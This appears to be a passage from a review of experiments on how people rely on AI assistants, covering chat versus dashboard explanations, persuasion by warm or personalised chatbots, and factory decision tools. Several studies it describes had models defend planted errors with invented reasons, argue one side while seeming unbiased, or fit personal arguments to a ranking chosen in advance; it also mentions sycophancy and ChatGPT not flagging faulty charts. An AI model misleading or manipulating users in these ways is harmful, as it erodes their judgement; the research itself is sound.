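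The statistical tests don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the chat gave users a better understanding of the AI and more trust in it than the dashboard did. Participants in the dashboard, scripted and steered groups rated their own understanding about equally. He and colleagues also measured understanding objectively, by comparing the three facts each participant called most important with the AI's own ranking. On this measure, the LLM group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations. The trust questionnaire had three parts, and only the part on how understandable and predictable the AI seemed differed between groups. The dashboard, scripted and steered groups scored higher on it than the verdict-only group, but neither of the two chat groups scored significantly higher than the dashboard group. The LLM group tended to report less trust than the other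 groups with explanations, though this could be due to chance.

The larger differences were in what people did:

| Group | Accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62% | 76% | 70% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 90% | 87% | 60% | 23% |
| Steered chat | 64% | 85% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
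| LLM chat | 63% | 87% | 93% | 48% | 11% |

He and colleagues report average accuracy and the two reliance measures. The two acceptance rates can be calculated from these averages, because a participant who rejects wrong advice in a yes-or-no decision must be right. On average, the LLM group agreed with the AI in 8.9 of 10 cases and was right in 6.3. If it accepted *r* right and *w* wrong verdicts, then *r* + *w* = 8.9 and *r* + (3 − *w*) = 6.3, which gives *r* = 6.1 out of 7 and *w* = 2.8 out of 3.

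All four groups with explanations gave up right answers for wrong advice significantly more often than the verdict-only group. The format of the explanations mattered less. Relative self-reliance was significantly lower with the LLM chat than with the dashboard, but the scripted and steered chats did not differ significantly from either. The evidence that explanations helped is weaker, because only the scripted chat led significantly more people to switch to correct advice than the verdict alone, and the overall test for that measure did not meet the stricter significance threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses. No group reached the 70% it would have scored by always following the AI, so none met Schemmer's definition of appropriate reliance.

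The figures for wrong advice come from only three cases, which were the same for every participant. In two of them the AI was wrong with high confidence, probably because the applicant's file looked typical, which could mislead a person too. This affects the absolute level of over-reliance more than the comparison between groups. The comparison with the LLM group is less reliable because the researchers recruited that group later, in a follow-up that was not in their registered plan. Its members may have differed from the other participants in ways that random assignment would have evened out.

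### Was it an illusion of understanding?

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. They inferred this illusion but did not measure it. To test for it directly, they could have asked participants to rate their understanding, explain how the AI reached a verdict, and then rate their understanding again.

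Some of their results fit the idea. Participants who felt that the explanations had taught them which facts mattered tended to have lower relative self-reliance (a correlation of −0.29). The LLM group also knew less than the other groups about what drove the verdicts, but rated its explanations about as clear and complete as the other groups rated theirs.

Another result counts against the idea that a false sense of understanding lowered relative self-reliance. Participants who did better on the objective measure of understanding also had lower relative self-reliance, with almost the same correlation (−0.30). If the idea were right, real understanding should have protected them. The measure is imperfect, though, since participants score higher when they weigh the facts as the AI does. Someone who has adopted the AI's view of loans will score well and will also follow the AI when it is wrong.

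Simpler causes could explain the LLM group's results equally well. Its members spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for the dashboard group and 22 for the verdict-only group. Everyone received £4 for an expected half hour, plus 5p per correct decision, so the LLM group had reason to stop arguing with the AI. They also saw different explanations. They asked for the general effect of a single fact about 4 times each, compared with about 14 times each in the scripted and steered groups. Some of them also asked GPT-4 directly whether the applicant was creditworthy. If GPT-4 repeated the AI's verdict, they may have taken it as a second opinion.

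### Searching for a house by chat or by form

In the loan experiment, the AI's verdict was fixed before the conversation began. The production manager's assistant responds only when she asks a question, and her questions determine what it looks up. *To Trust or Not To Trust* (Gupta, Basu and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment at the same university that is closer to her situation in this respect. Participants played a student looking for a place to live in Delft with three or five requirements, such as a maximum rent or a nearby supermarket. They entered these in either a chat or a web form, and the system recommended one house. They could submit it or look through the full list, in which exactly one house met every requirement. Half the participants were recommended the correct house as long as they had entered the requirements properly, and the other half were recommended a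 randomly chosen wrong one.

The analysis covered 228 people, who each did two searches with the same system:

| Interface and recommendation | Trust score (1–5) | Looked at all houses | Submitted the right house | Minutes per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, correct | 3.87 | 38% | 65% | 3.5 |
| Chat, wrong | 3.45 | 65% | 42% | 3.9 |
| Form, correct | 2.35 | 72% | 63% | 4.6 |
| Form, wrong | 2.37 | 86% | 53% | 5.3 |

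Chat users reported far more trust than form users and checked less often. When the recommendation was correct, they found the right house about as often as form users and were a minute faster. When it was wrong, they found the right house less often. Nobody could succeed in that condition without looking at the list, so the success rate among those who looked must have been about 65% with the chat (42 out of 65) and 62% with the form (53 out of 86). Chat users who looked therefore did no worse than form users who looked. The difference in how often they checked is large, but the gap of about ten percentage points in final success, with some 110 searches in each group, could still be chance.

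Other results in the same table favour the chat. Trust in the chat was lower when its recommendations were wrong, while trust in the form was the same either way. Chat users also adjusted their checking more, by 27 percentage points compared with 14 for form users. Lee and See would call this better resolution, since trust and checking changed more with the quality of the system. The adjustment was still not enough, because users didn't look at the list in a third of the searches with a faulty chat.

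Much of the difference in trust scores may not have concerned trust. The trust score was the average of a 26-question survey on recommender systems, and most of the questions were about things like ease of use and the quality of the interface. Gupta and colleagues reused six of the survey's eight categories for a separate satisfaction score, and the two scores moved together. The form scored only 2.2 for satisfaction, well below the midpoint of the scale, even when its recommendations were correct. The experiment may therefore have measured how much more pleasant the chat was to use than the form. In an experiment by He and colleagues, participants found a dashboard about as engaging as a chat, and their trust in the two did not differ significantly.

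### Contradiction from a chatbot or a person

A chat could influence people partly because its conversational form resembles talking to a person. If so, the same messages from a person should have at least as much influence. In *Chatbots as decision aids*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) gave 48 people 20 multiple-choice questions on wilderness survival through a workplace messaging app. Half appeared to be chatting with a chatbot called COCCO and half with a researcher called Hugo, but an experimenter sent both sets of messages from the same script. On half the questions, the assistant contradicted the participant's first answer, sometimes with a hint, and let the participant change it.

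Participants changed their answer 63.7% of the time when the chatbot contradicted them and 31% of the time when the researcher did. When the contradiction came without a hint, the figures were 50% and 12.8%. The chatbot contradicted participants whether or not they were right and had hints prepared against every answer, so the percentages measure compliance and don't show how many changes were for the worse.

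Participants sent Hugo 75 messages justifying an answer and 61 expressing doubt, compared with 4 and 15 to the chatbot, COCCO. They seem to have argued with Hugo, which may be why they resisted him, since someone who has just defended her answer may be less willing to drop it. They asked COCCO for hints about three times as often as they asked Hugo, treating it more like a reference book. But Hugo and COCCO differed in more than their labels. COCCO replied in about 2 seconds and Hugo in about 12, and Hugo had a smiling photograph, a typing indicator and occasional spelling mistakes. Any of these differences could have contributed to the resistance. With 24 people in each group, the exact percentages are also uncertain.

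More surprisingly, people followed the chatbot while suspecting that it was misleading them. Those who changed their answers more often for COCCO thought they had scored worse (a correlation of −0.56), but there was no such link for Hugo. About a third of participants in each group commented that the assistant might not be leading them to the right answers. A low trust rating at the end of such a session would be weak evidence of how often the person had complied. Amiot and colleagues did not separately vary the assistant's warmth or personal style, as other experiments do.

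### Questioning a model that defends its errors

Liu and colleagues gave all their participants a chat based on GPT-4, so their study of planted errors cannot show whether chat is better or worse than fixed advice. It does give a close view of what people do during a conversation that contains errors. The three tasks tested different ways of checking:

- **Survival ranking.** Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or in the desert, using only common sense. The model presented a wrong ranking. For example, it placed matches third on the moon, where experts place them last.
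- **Article summary.** Participants summarised a 700-word article on sneezing, which they could check the model's text against. The researchers had altered 11 details in the model's version.
- **Trip plan.** Participants collected places and prices for a visit to Copenhagen and could search the web. The model's suggestions contained 20 errors.

For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. For the ranking, Liu and colleagues measured how far each participant's order was from the experts' order, with the model and without it, and took the difference. They then rescaled these differences so that the least affected participant scored 0 and the most affected scored 1, which means that a participant who scored 0 may still have been influenced by the model. On average, rankings were significantly worse with the model than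 without it.

To find patterns in the logs, the researchers cut each session into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and had a program group similar sequences of clicks, scrolling and typing. Of 154 groups, 54 passed their tests of consistency, and 18 of those went with clearly high or low over-reliance. They describe five patterns:

1. In the trip task, heavy copying went with more remaining errors. These participants copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who kept fewer errors did so one to three times and edited the result.
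2. Participants who kept fewer errors often began the summary and the trip plan by scrolling slowly through the task before they asked the model anything. Some said they had first formed a rough idea of their own.
3. In the ranking task, seven participants with high scores went back to the model's list for almost every item. Seventeen with low scores read the reply once and then ranked the items by themselves.
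4. In the summary task, participants with high scores moved quickly to obvious places on the page and pasted long passages there, while those with low scores corrected individual words and phrases.
5. Nine participants in the ranking task paused, wrote and rewrote a question to the model, and then accepted its answer. All had high scores.

Some of the questions in the fifth pattern were sensible objections, such as that there was no air on the moon. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the model and wrote that "it convinced me". But the questions had little chance of exposing the errors, because the researchers had instructed the model to defend its ranking and invent convincing reasons for it. In tests without users, many models abandon correct answers under mild pressure. So whether a follow-up question helps depends on the model as much as on the user.

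The evidence for the five patterns is also weaker than it appears from the number of windows. Every window from a session is assigned the participant's score for the whole task, so a minute of careful reading by someone who later pasted everything counts as a minute of high over-reliance. A group of windows passed one of the consistency tests if its scores in two halves of the data did not differ significantly, but a small group may have passed only because there was too little data to detect a difference.

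### Do the experiments themselves make people careless?

Participants who have to judge dozens of invented cases for a small payment may stop paying attention, and researchers would then record their inattention as over-reliance. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues listed studies that had reported over-reliance and found that participants typically faced 20 to 50 cases each. The list included experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants classified 50 texts or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test.

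An experiment then tested this suspicion on 47 people, who read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options with the help of an AI. Every block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong AI prediction, which let the researchers track over-reliance over time. Half the participants did all the blocks in one session, and the others took a break of at least an hour between blocks.

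In the single session, the fitted trend for accepting the wrong prediction rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last. Participants who saw no explanations went from spending about 24 seconds on each biography to about 10. Both changes fit the objection, but shorter sessions did not clearly help. In the group with breaks, over-reliance also rose among participants who saw explanations, and it fell slightly among those who didn't. One analysis found the group with breaks more over-reliant on average, while another found no significant difference. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have annoyed them more than they rested them. People may also come to trust an AI over time however researchers schedule the cases, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question open.

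Long series of tasks can't explain all the results on conversation. In the housing experiment, chat users checked less than form users even though participants did only two searches of about four or five minutes. In the loan experiment, every group judged the same ten cases, so the number of cases alone can't explain the differences between groups. The time spent on the cases could, because the groups with more elaborate explanations worked longer for the same basic pay.

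The objection applies more strongly to the absolute figures. When a system recommends the wrong house every time, or a model defends 20 errors about Copenhagen, careless acceptance is far more harmful than it would be with an assistant that is usually right. The factory manager also learns whether machine 7 had a fault once someone inspects it, and she can adjust her trust for next time. Participants in a single session have little opportunity to do that. Both the loan experiment and the study of planted errors used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but people might then check less, and neither experiment measured the net effect.

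## Experiments on assistants that adapt to the user

In most of these experiments, the assistant took little account of who was asking, but commercial assistants increasingly adapt to the user. ChatGPT and Claude can store facts about a user's work and interests and use them in later answers. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) cites a ChatGPT feature from June 2026 that lets users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". A factory's assistant could likewise record that the production manager has an order due on Friday and prefers short answers.

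"Context-aware" can mean that the assistant uses facts about the user's situation in its answer, for instance by comparing the cost of stopping machine 7 with the cost of delivering Friday's order late. It can also mean that the assistant matches its tone or style to the user, with short replies or a friendly greeting. Some systems also adapt to the user's trust in order to correct it, but the experiments below did not try to do this.

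Facts about the manager's situation are a good reason to trust an answer if they improve it. She can also check them, since she knows when the order is due. But personal details can also make an answer feel relevant without improving it. An analogy from her hobby gives no information about the state of a bearing, though its familiarity may make the explanation seem more trustworthy.

Plain wording can help people because it makes an answer easier to understand and therefore easier to question. People also tend to respond well to those who resemble them or sound kind, but neither quality makes an answer more accurate. Warmth may even be a reason for caution. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training a model to be warm can lower its accuracy and increase sycophancy.

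### An assistant that argues against the experts

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang tested both kinds of adaptation on 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended a budget for them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then each questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards they made the decision again and rated their confidence again.

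The researchers wrote the counterarguments in advance, so every group received the same ones. The warm assistant added praise ("Great question") and emojis. The contextualised assistant announced that it would explain things through the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and then used analogies and terms from them. Combining the two features gave four groups:

| Assistant | Moved from approval to rejection (all participants) | Moved to rejection (initial approvers only) | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) |
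|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal context | 40% | 60% | 11.5 |
| Neutral, personal context | 38% | 54% | 4.4 |
| Warm, no personal context | 41% | 58% | 4.0 |
| Warm, personal context | 44% | 56% | 8.2 |

Overall, approval of the budget fell from 71% to 33%. Neither warmth nor personal context detectably affected these decisions. They did affect confidence in the experts, which fell most after a conversation with the plain assistant. Adding either feature alone made the assistant less persuasive, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one.

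Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies may have diluted the argument by adding about 21 words per answer that were irrelevant to the budget. Praise and personal references may also have looked like attempts to persuade. The experiment did not test these explanations. When the researchers controlled for answer length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and context were no longer significant, but the interaction between them was.

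The 38% to 44% of participants who changed their decision did not necessarily over-rely on the assistant. The question was designed to have no right answer, so a participant who changed her mind after hearing new arguments may have acted sensibly.

The result also doesn't establish Yazan and colleagues' suggestion that people defer to an AI more readily than to an expert. No group heard the same objections from a person or read them on paper. The experts had no chance to reply to the assistant, which always had the last word and ended each answer by encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget.

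The questionnaire at the end measured two forms of trust. Emotional trust meant feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant. Competent trust meant believing it was unbiased and honest and had integrity. Only competent trust predicted who rejected the budget after the conversation, after controlling for their first decision (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, *p* = 0.04). Despite its name, this scale measures perceived honesty more than perceived ability. Participants who considered the assistant unbiased were mistaken, because the researchers had instructed it to argue one side.

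Participants answered these questions after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant as honest because they had just followed it. Neither warmth nor personal context detectably changed either form of trust. People who said they were more familiar with AI terms such as "token" and "prompt" reported less trust in the assistant's competence, but they were more likely to reject the budget.

### Personal arguments for a ranking chosen in advance

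Rahman and colleagues separately measured what people thought of the AI, how much they felt it had influenced them, and how much they changed their decision. Their 240 participants, all Americans with some stock market experience, ranked three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and participants saw market data and arguments for and against each one. They then discussed the ranking with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again.

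Before each conversation, the software assigned the assistant one of the six possible rankings, regardless of which one the participant had chosen. The assistant presented this ranking as its own judgement and defended it. In the style condition, it adjusted the length, tone, punctuation and hedging of its replies based on the participant's answers to a personality questionnaire. In the context condition, every reply connected the argument to a fact about the participant's life, such as age, occupation or income. A quarter of the participants received both forms of adaptation, a quarter received only style, a quarter received only context, and a quarter received neither.

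The main differences came from context:

| Outcome | Without personal context | With personal context |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Considered its ranking right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted its performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Liked it (1–5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Shift in investment ratings towards its ranking (points) | 27.4 | 27.6 |

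Participants who received personal arguments changed their rankings more often and felt more influenced. Their opinion of the AI did not detectably change on any of seven measures, which included its likeability, intelligence and moral trustworthiness, and their willingness to use it again. An additional analysis suggested that any effect on six of the measures was small, though the researchers chose the threshold for "small" after collecting the data. The result for likeability was inconclusive.

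Awareness of influence was associated with a change of decision, but opinions of the AI were not. Rahman and colleagues conclude that people can recognise influence without resisting it. The order of the questions weakens this conclusion somewhat, because participants rated the AI's influence after ranking the companies a second time. Someone who noticed that her ranking had changed could have inferred that the AI had influenced her, even if she had not been aware of it during the conversation, when she could still have resisted.

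Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The shift in the last row of the table combines the rise in rating for the company the AI ranked first with the fall in rating for the one it ranked last. Personal arguments changed how people ranked the companies, but this shift was practically the same with and without personal context. The claim that personal arguments changed decisions therefore rests on the rankings.

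The AI's ranking did not depend on a participant's age or income, though these can be good reasons to prefer one investment over another. Two people of the same age and income could have received opposite recommendations, each with an explanation of why it suited that person's circumstances. A participant could not tell this from her own conversation. For the production manager, the equivalent would be an assistant that cites Friday's order as a reason to stop the machine, but would have cited the same order as a reason to let it run.

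Matching the AI's style to the participant had less effect. Of the participants who received a matched style, 53.3% changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% of those who did not, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants also barely noticed the matching. Their ratings of how well the AI suited their way of communicating rose by only half a point on a seven-point scale, while ratings of how much it used their personal situation rose by more than two points. A more noticeable adaptation might have had a larger effect.

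Participants who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards its ranking, although they tended to consider that ranking less right. Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence that scepticism does not prevent influence, but these participants also had more room to move. Movement as a fraction of the available distance was unrelated to how far away participants had started. Personal context still had an effect on this measure.

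It is unclear why personal context made people change their decisions more often in this experiment but not in the one on flood protection. One plausible reason is that income and age are relevant to how much investment risk a person should take, while a hobby is irrelevant to a city's flood budget. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang, Kagawa and Baba that is consistent with this. Users agreed with the AI more in two of three tasks when explanations addressed their own criteria for the decision. The two main experiments also differed in the type of decision and in how often the assistant mentioned personal facts, so comparing them cannot show why their results differed.

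### Checking a warm or neutral chatbot

Researchers can measure over-reliance only when they know that some answers are wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with four options each. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 answered three of the questions correctly and three incorrectly. For example, it might name Asian elephants as the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one, which added enthusiasm and emojis.

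Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Most participants visited websites other than AI tools either on all six questions (82 people) or on none (63 people).

Trust in chatbots predicted how people checked answers much better than the correctness of the answer did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit websites or consult another AI tool, and more likely to send further questions to the same chatbot. Neither the correctness of the answer nor the warmth of the chatbot detectably affected checking. People visited websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

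Yazan and colleagues describe this trust as existing before the task, but they measured it afterwards. A participant who had looked up several answers and found errors might have reported less trust as a result, so checking could have affected trust as well as being affected by it.

It is also unsurprising that an answer's correctness did not predict whether participants checked it. The researchers used common misconceptions as the wrong answers, gave right and wrong answers a similar structure, and made sure the links worked, so participants could hardly recognise most errors before checking. The finding still matters in practice because it means users could not limit their checking to the answers that needed it.

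Participants who trusted the chatbot more were right more often when it was right and wrong more often when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out across the six questions, so greater trust neither improved nor reduced overall accuracy. Visiting more websites did not detectably improve accuracy either. People who generally consulted other AI tools did better, but they did no better on the questions where they used such tools more than usual, so their advantage may have come from other differences between them and the other participants.

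Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (*p* = 0.03). Someone with an even chance of agreeing with the neutral chatbot would agree with the warm one about 67% of the time. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters most when users face conflicting information after a wrong answer. But the estimated effect was almost as large for right answers, at a factor of about 1.9 (*p* = 0.057). A simpler interpretation is that warmth made people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Even this is uncertain, because the effect was not significant when the researchers analysed all the answers together (*p* = 0.077).

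Warmth also did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Less agreement with the chatbot does not always mean more correct answers, because a participant who rejects its wrong answer can still choose one of the two other wrong options.

An experiment at Delft University of Technology suggests that an assistant's persona, the character its language conveys, can affect whether people check its sources. Earlier work had found that people who clicked on sources relied on an LLM more appropriately, but that few people clicked. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) tested whether persona could lead people to open sources. They had 57 people search for health information with one of two assistants, which differed in warmth and formality.

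Degachi and colleagues conclude that persona design is a promising way to influence how often people use source pages. Its effects on checking and perceived risk depended on health literacy, a person's ability to find and understand health information, so one tone may not suit every user. The experiment averaged fewer than 30 people per assistant, so its results can only suggest a design to test further. Because the two personas differed in both warmth and formality, the experiment cannot identify which feature matters.

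### Whether adaptation changes decisions or feelings

The flood and investment experiments do not support the idea that adaptation changes decisions by making people like or trust the assistant more. In the investment experiment, personal arguments changed rankings without detectably improving people's opinion of the AI. In the flood experiment, many people changed their decision after talking to an assistant that did not adapt to them. An assistant's arguments, and whether its personal references seem relevant to the choice, probably affect the decision more than a friendly or familiar tone.

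Style may have more influence on feelings. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruijten in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved opinions of the system but did not make it more persuasive. They also describe a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people placed more emotional trust in the financial adviser that gave worse advice. A satisfaction survey could therefore give the worse assistant a higher score and miss the influence of personal arguments.

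People can also misjudge how persuasive an assistant is. In an experiment by Eder and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues also cite, participants considered models that shared their opinions the most persuasive, but changed their opinions least after talking to them. This is partly to be expected, since people who already agree have little reason to change their minds. A company that wants to know whether its assistant influences managers would do better to record the managers' decisions before and after the conversation than to ask them how persuasive the assistant seemed.

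It is still unclear whether personal facts lead to worse decisions. The two experiments that varied them used questions without a right answer. The quiz with known wrong answers varied only the chatbot's tone. To find out, researchers would have to give the production manager right and wrong advice about machine 7, with and without a mention of Friday's order.

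## Studies of charts and dashboards in conversational support

The experiments on loans, houses and investments tested advice in words or a ready-made recommendation. The production manager can ask the assistant why output fell, but she can also look for the cause herself on a dashboard of her factory's data. If she asks the assistant, the reply may include a chart, which she has to judge as well as the words.

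### Cognitive fit theory

Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to explain the results of earlier experiments on graphs and tables. According to the theory, a representation helps when it matches the mental work the task requires. If the manager wants to know exactly how many minutes machine 7 lost on Tuesday, she can read the number in a table, but with a bar chart she has to estimate it from the height of a bar. If she wants to know whether the losses are growing, she can see the slope immediately in a line chart, but with a table she has to picture it from a column of figures. When the match is poor, she has to translate one form into the other, which takes time and effort and can introduce mistakes.

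Figliè and colleagues extend the theory to conversation. A dashboard keeps many figures in view together, whereas a chat delivers them one after another, so a user who wants to compare them must scroll back or remember them. This suggests that a chat should work well for a single fact and less well when the user has to weigh many at once.

The opposite is also plausible, because an LLM can combine the facts itself and so might save more work as the task gets harder. Older studies comparing text and visual interfaces cannot settle this, because their text interfaces did not combine facts for the user. In a 2003 experiment by Speier and Morris, for example, people were more accurate with a text-based interface on simple tasks and with a visual one on complex tasks.

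For *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people after each had used both a dashboard and an LLM chatbot to make simulated factory decisions. The chatbot appeared to save effort by taking people more directly to the information they needed. The dashboard was still useful for getting an overview and verifying answers, because it showed more clearly how the data led to the decision. Eighteen of the 20 came from computer science, so they may have found both tools easier to use than factory managers would.

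### A chatbot and a dashboard in the same factory

The team then ran a larger experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries. Software assigned 64 of them to a chatbot based on GPT-4o and 70 to a dashboard, keeping the groups similar in data skills and familiarity with each type of tool. Both tools used the same year of simulated machine data.

The managers did three tasks:

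1. They found the day in May on which the factory consumed the most energy.
2. They chose the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, and a second-best choice.
3. They assigned three specialist crews (maintenance, process and quality) to three machines, no two of which could belong to the same family.

Figliè and colleagues calculated the complexity of each task in advance by counting the pieces of information each step needed and adding two points for every link between steps. The third task needed 19 pieces of information over its five steps and had six links, so its complexity was 19 + 2 × 6 = 31.

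| Task | Complexity | Accuracy, chat / dashboard (0–1) | Seconds, chat / dashboard | Extra workload with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of highest consumption | 3 | 0.93 / 0.86 | 81 / 118 | 1.74 |
| Power-down feature | 9 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 209 / 181 | 0.91 |
| Three crews | 31 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 380 / 339 | 0.78 |

The clearest difference was in workload, which participants rated after each task on a standard questionnaire. Across the three tasks, the dashboard group reported more workload than the chat group, by 1.096 units on the statistical model's scale (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.49), which is not the same as the questionnaire's scale. In a simpler analysis in the paper's appendix, a randomly chosen chat user would report less workload than a randomly chosen dashboard user about 75% of the time, counting ties as half.

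Average accuracy was 0.756 with the chat and 0.730 with the dashboard, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.188). The confidence interval runs from about 1 percentage point in the dashboard's favour to 6 in the chat's favour. The results are therefore compatible with a modest advantage for the chat, but not with a large advantage for either.

The averages don't show how results changed over the three tasks. On the first, chat users were 37 seconds faster and scored about 8 points higher. On the third, they were slower and scored slightly lower, though both differences could be due to chance. The chat's accuracy advantage fell by about 11 points from the first task to the third, a statistically significant drop.

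The paper's discussion does not match its results in two places. According to the discussion, the chat's workload advantage "disappeared" as complexity increased. The advantage did shrink by more than half, but the estimate for the third task is still 0.78, with an interval from 0.29 to 1.26. It also reports that no single task showed a reliable difference in accuracy, although the interval for the first task excludes zero and a separate check in the appendix gives *p* = 0.021.

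### Why the chat lost its lead

Figliè and colleagues had predicted that the chat's advantage would shrink on harder tasks, and it did. But difficulty may not be the reason, because every participant did the tasks in the same order, from easiest to hardest. By the third task, people in the dashboard group had used it for about five minutes and had learned where things were. The chat was easier to learn, so its users had less to gain from practice. The chat's advantage might therefore have shrunk even if all three tasks had been equally hard.

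The tasks came in a fixed order because the later ones assumed knowledge that participants gained in the earlier ones. But with this order, the experiment cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of practice. Giving some managers the hardest task first, after thorough training on their tool, would help separate the two.

Cognitive fit theory also does not easily explain the detailed results. Finding the highest day in a month is a comparison, which should favor a chart, yet people did better with the chat. The two later tasks were analytical, which Vessey would class as mostly symbolic, so they should have suited a text interface, but people no longer did better with the chat. Figliè and colleagues suggest that on the first task the effort of learning the dashboard outweighed any benefit from its charts. For the later tasks, they cite a 2007 version of the theory, in which people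 use visual representations to cope with complex analysis. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either one separately.

The accuracy figures for the third task also need care, because the task had no single right answer and the researchers ranked the possible choices with a formula. For the maintenance crew, for instance, the formula weighted lost availability at 40%, downtime at 40% and alarms at 15%. A manager who thought alarms mattered more could lose points for a defensible choice. Since the researchers used the same formula for both groups, this affects the absolute scores more than the comparison.

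The task descriptions may also have helped chat users. The third one listed the indicators to check for each crew, and chat users could paste this text into the conversation. Of the 64 chat users, 29 pasted at least part of a task, and they were about 59 seconds faster on average than the others, with no detectable difference in accuracy or workload. The production manager has no such text to paste, because she knows only that output fell, and she would have to work out for herself which indicators matter.

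### Whether managers would act on the answer

After each task, the managers also rated how likely they would be to act on the tool's information. Although the chat was easier to use, willingness to act on this information alone did not differ reliably between the groups (*p* = 0.438). The groups also did not differ when the question added a colleague's second opinion.

Chat users did report more willingness than dashboard users to rely on the answer when the question added a check with another analytical tool (*p* = 0.009). Figliè and colleagues take this as a sign that external verification matters more for conversational support, which fits what the smaller study suggested about the dashboard's value for verification. Another possible reason is that dashboard users already had an analytical tool, so a second one may have seemed to add little. The result comes from one of three new, unvalidated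 questions, and the researchers treat it as exploratory.

All three questions measured intentions and not behaviour, so the experiment provides no rate of over-reliance for either tool.

People with weaker data skills may have benefited more from the chat. Among the managers who rated their own skills lowest, chat users scored about 12 points higher on accuracy, while the other groups showed no reliable difference. But the planned comparison between the highest and lowest skill levels was not significant, and people can misjudge their own skills. If the pattern is real, the users who benefit most from a chat are also the least prepared to notice when its analysis is wrong.

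### Novices who ask for a chart

Figliè and colleagues treat chat as a language interface and compare it with the dashboard's charts. General-purpose assistants combine the two by drawing a chart and describing it. Lee and colleagues reviewed 60 ChatGPT sessions in which 20 novices each did three tasks, such as showing a film investor which genres typically perform better. The novices had no time limit and wrote down three to five findings after each task.

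ChatGPT produced 178 charts in the 60 sessions. The researchers judged 22 of them unusable and another 20 less usable, about 24% in total. ChatGPT did not identify any of these 42 charts as faulty. In 30 cases it suggested an improvement but presented it as optional, and in the other 12 it did not mention the fault.

Participants were still fairly confident and satisfied, with average ratings of 3.73 and 3.93 out of 5. In interviews, some said they trusted ChatGPT partly because it could follow their instructions, and others mentioned how clear the charts looked. One participant praised a chart as clear and easy to understand, although this person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each. A chart can look tidy even when the calculation behind it doesn't suit the question, and in logs of real use, people also did less checking when an output looked finished.

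Participants tried to verify the data only three times in 60 sessions, for example by asking which equation ChatGPT had used. Several said they had doubts about its accuracy, but they seldom acted on them unless something looked wrong. The count may miss some checks, because participants could compare a chart with the data file without mentioning it in the conversation. The tasks were also role-play with no consequences, and people may check more when they have to defend a decision to a plant director.

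The participants wrote down only 11 incorrect findings. Each session produced three to five findings, so the total was between 180 and 300, and roughly 4% to 6% were wrong. None of the 11 was copied from ChatGPT's text. The participants had misread the charts, and ten of the errors came from charts with design problems. This suggests that an assistant can lead people into error without making a false statement, by drawing a chart that is hard to read.

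Participants often could not fix the faults they noticed. They tried 16 times to make a cluttered chart more readable, and 11 of these attempts failed. Each request can cause the assistant to redraw the whole chart, which may change parts that were fine. One participant asked for a single adjustment and reported that it "completely wrecked the entire chart". Some requests were also unsound. When one participant asked to put two variables on separate axes, ChatGPT did so without objecting.

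Better training would probably reduce such mistakes, but even experienced analysts find an AI's analysis hard to verify. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, as earlier evidence of this.

### Two charts with opposite trends

Two participants in the ChatGPT study asked about film budgets and revenue over time and received line charts of almost identical design. The charts showed opposite trends because ChatGPT had plotted yearly means in one session and yearly totals in the other.

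Invented figures for budgets show how this can happen:

| Year | Films in the data | Mean budget ($ million) | Total budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 2000 | 20 | 30 | 600 |
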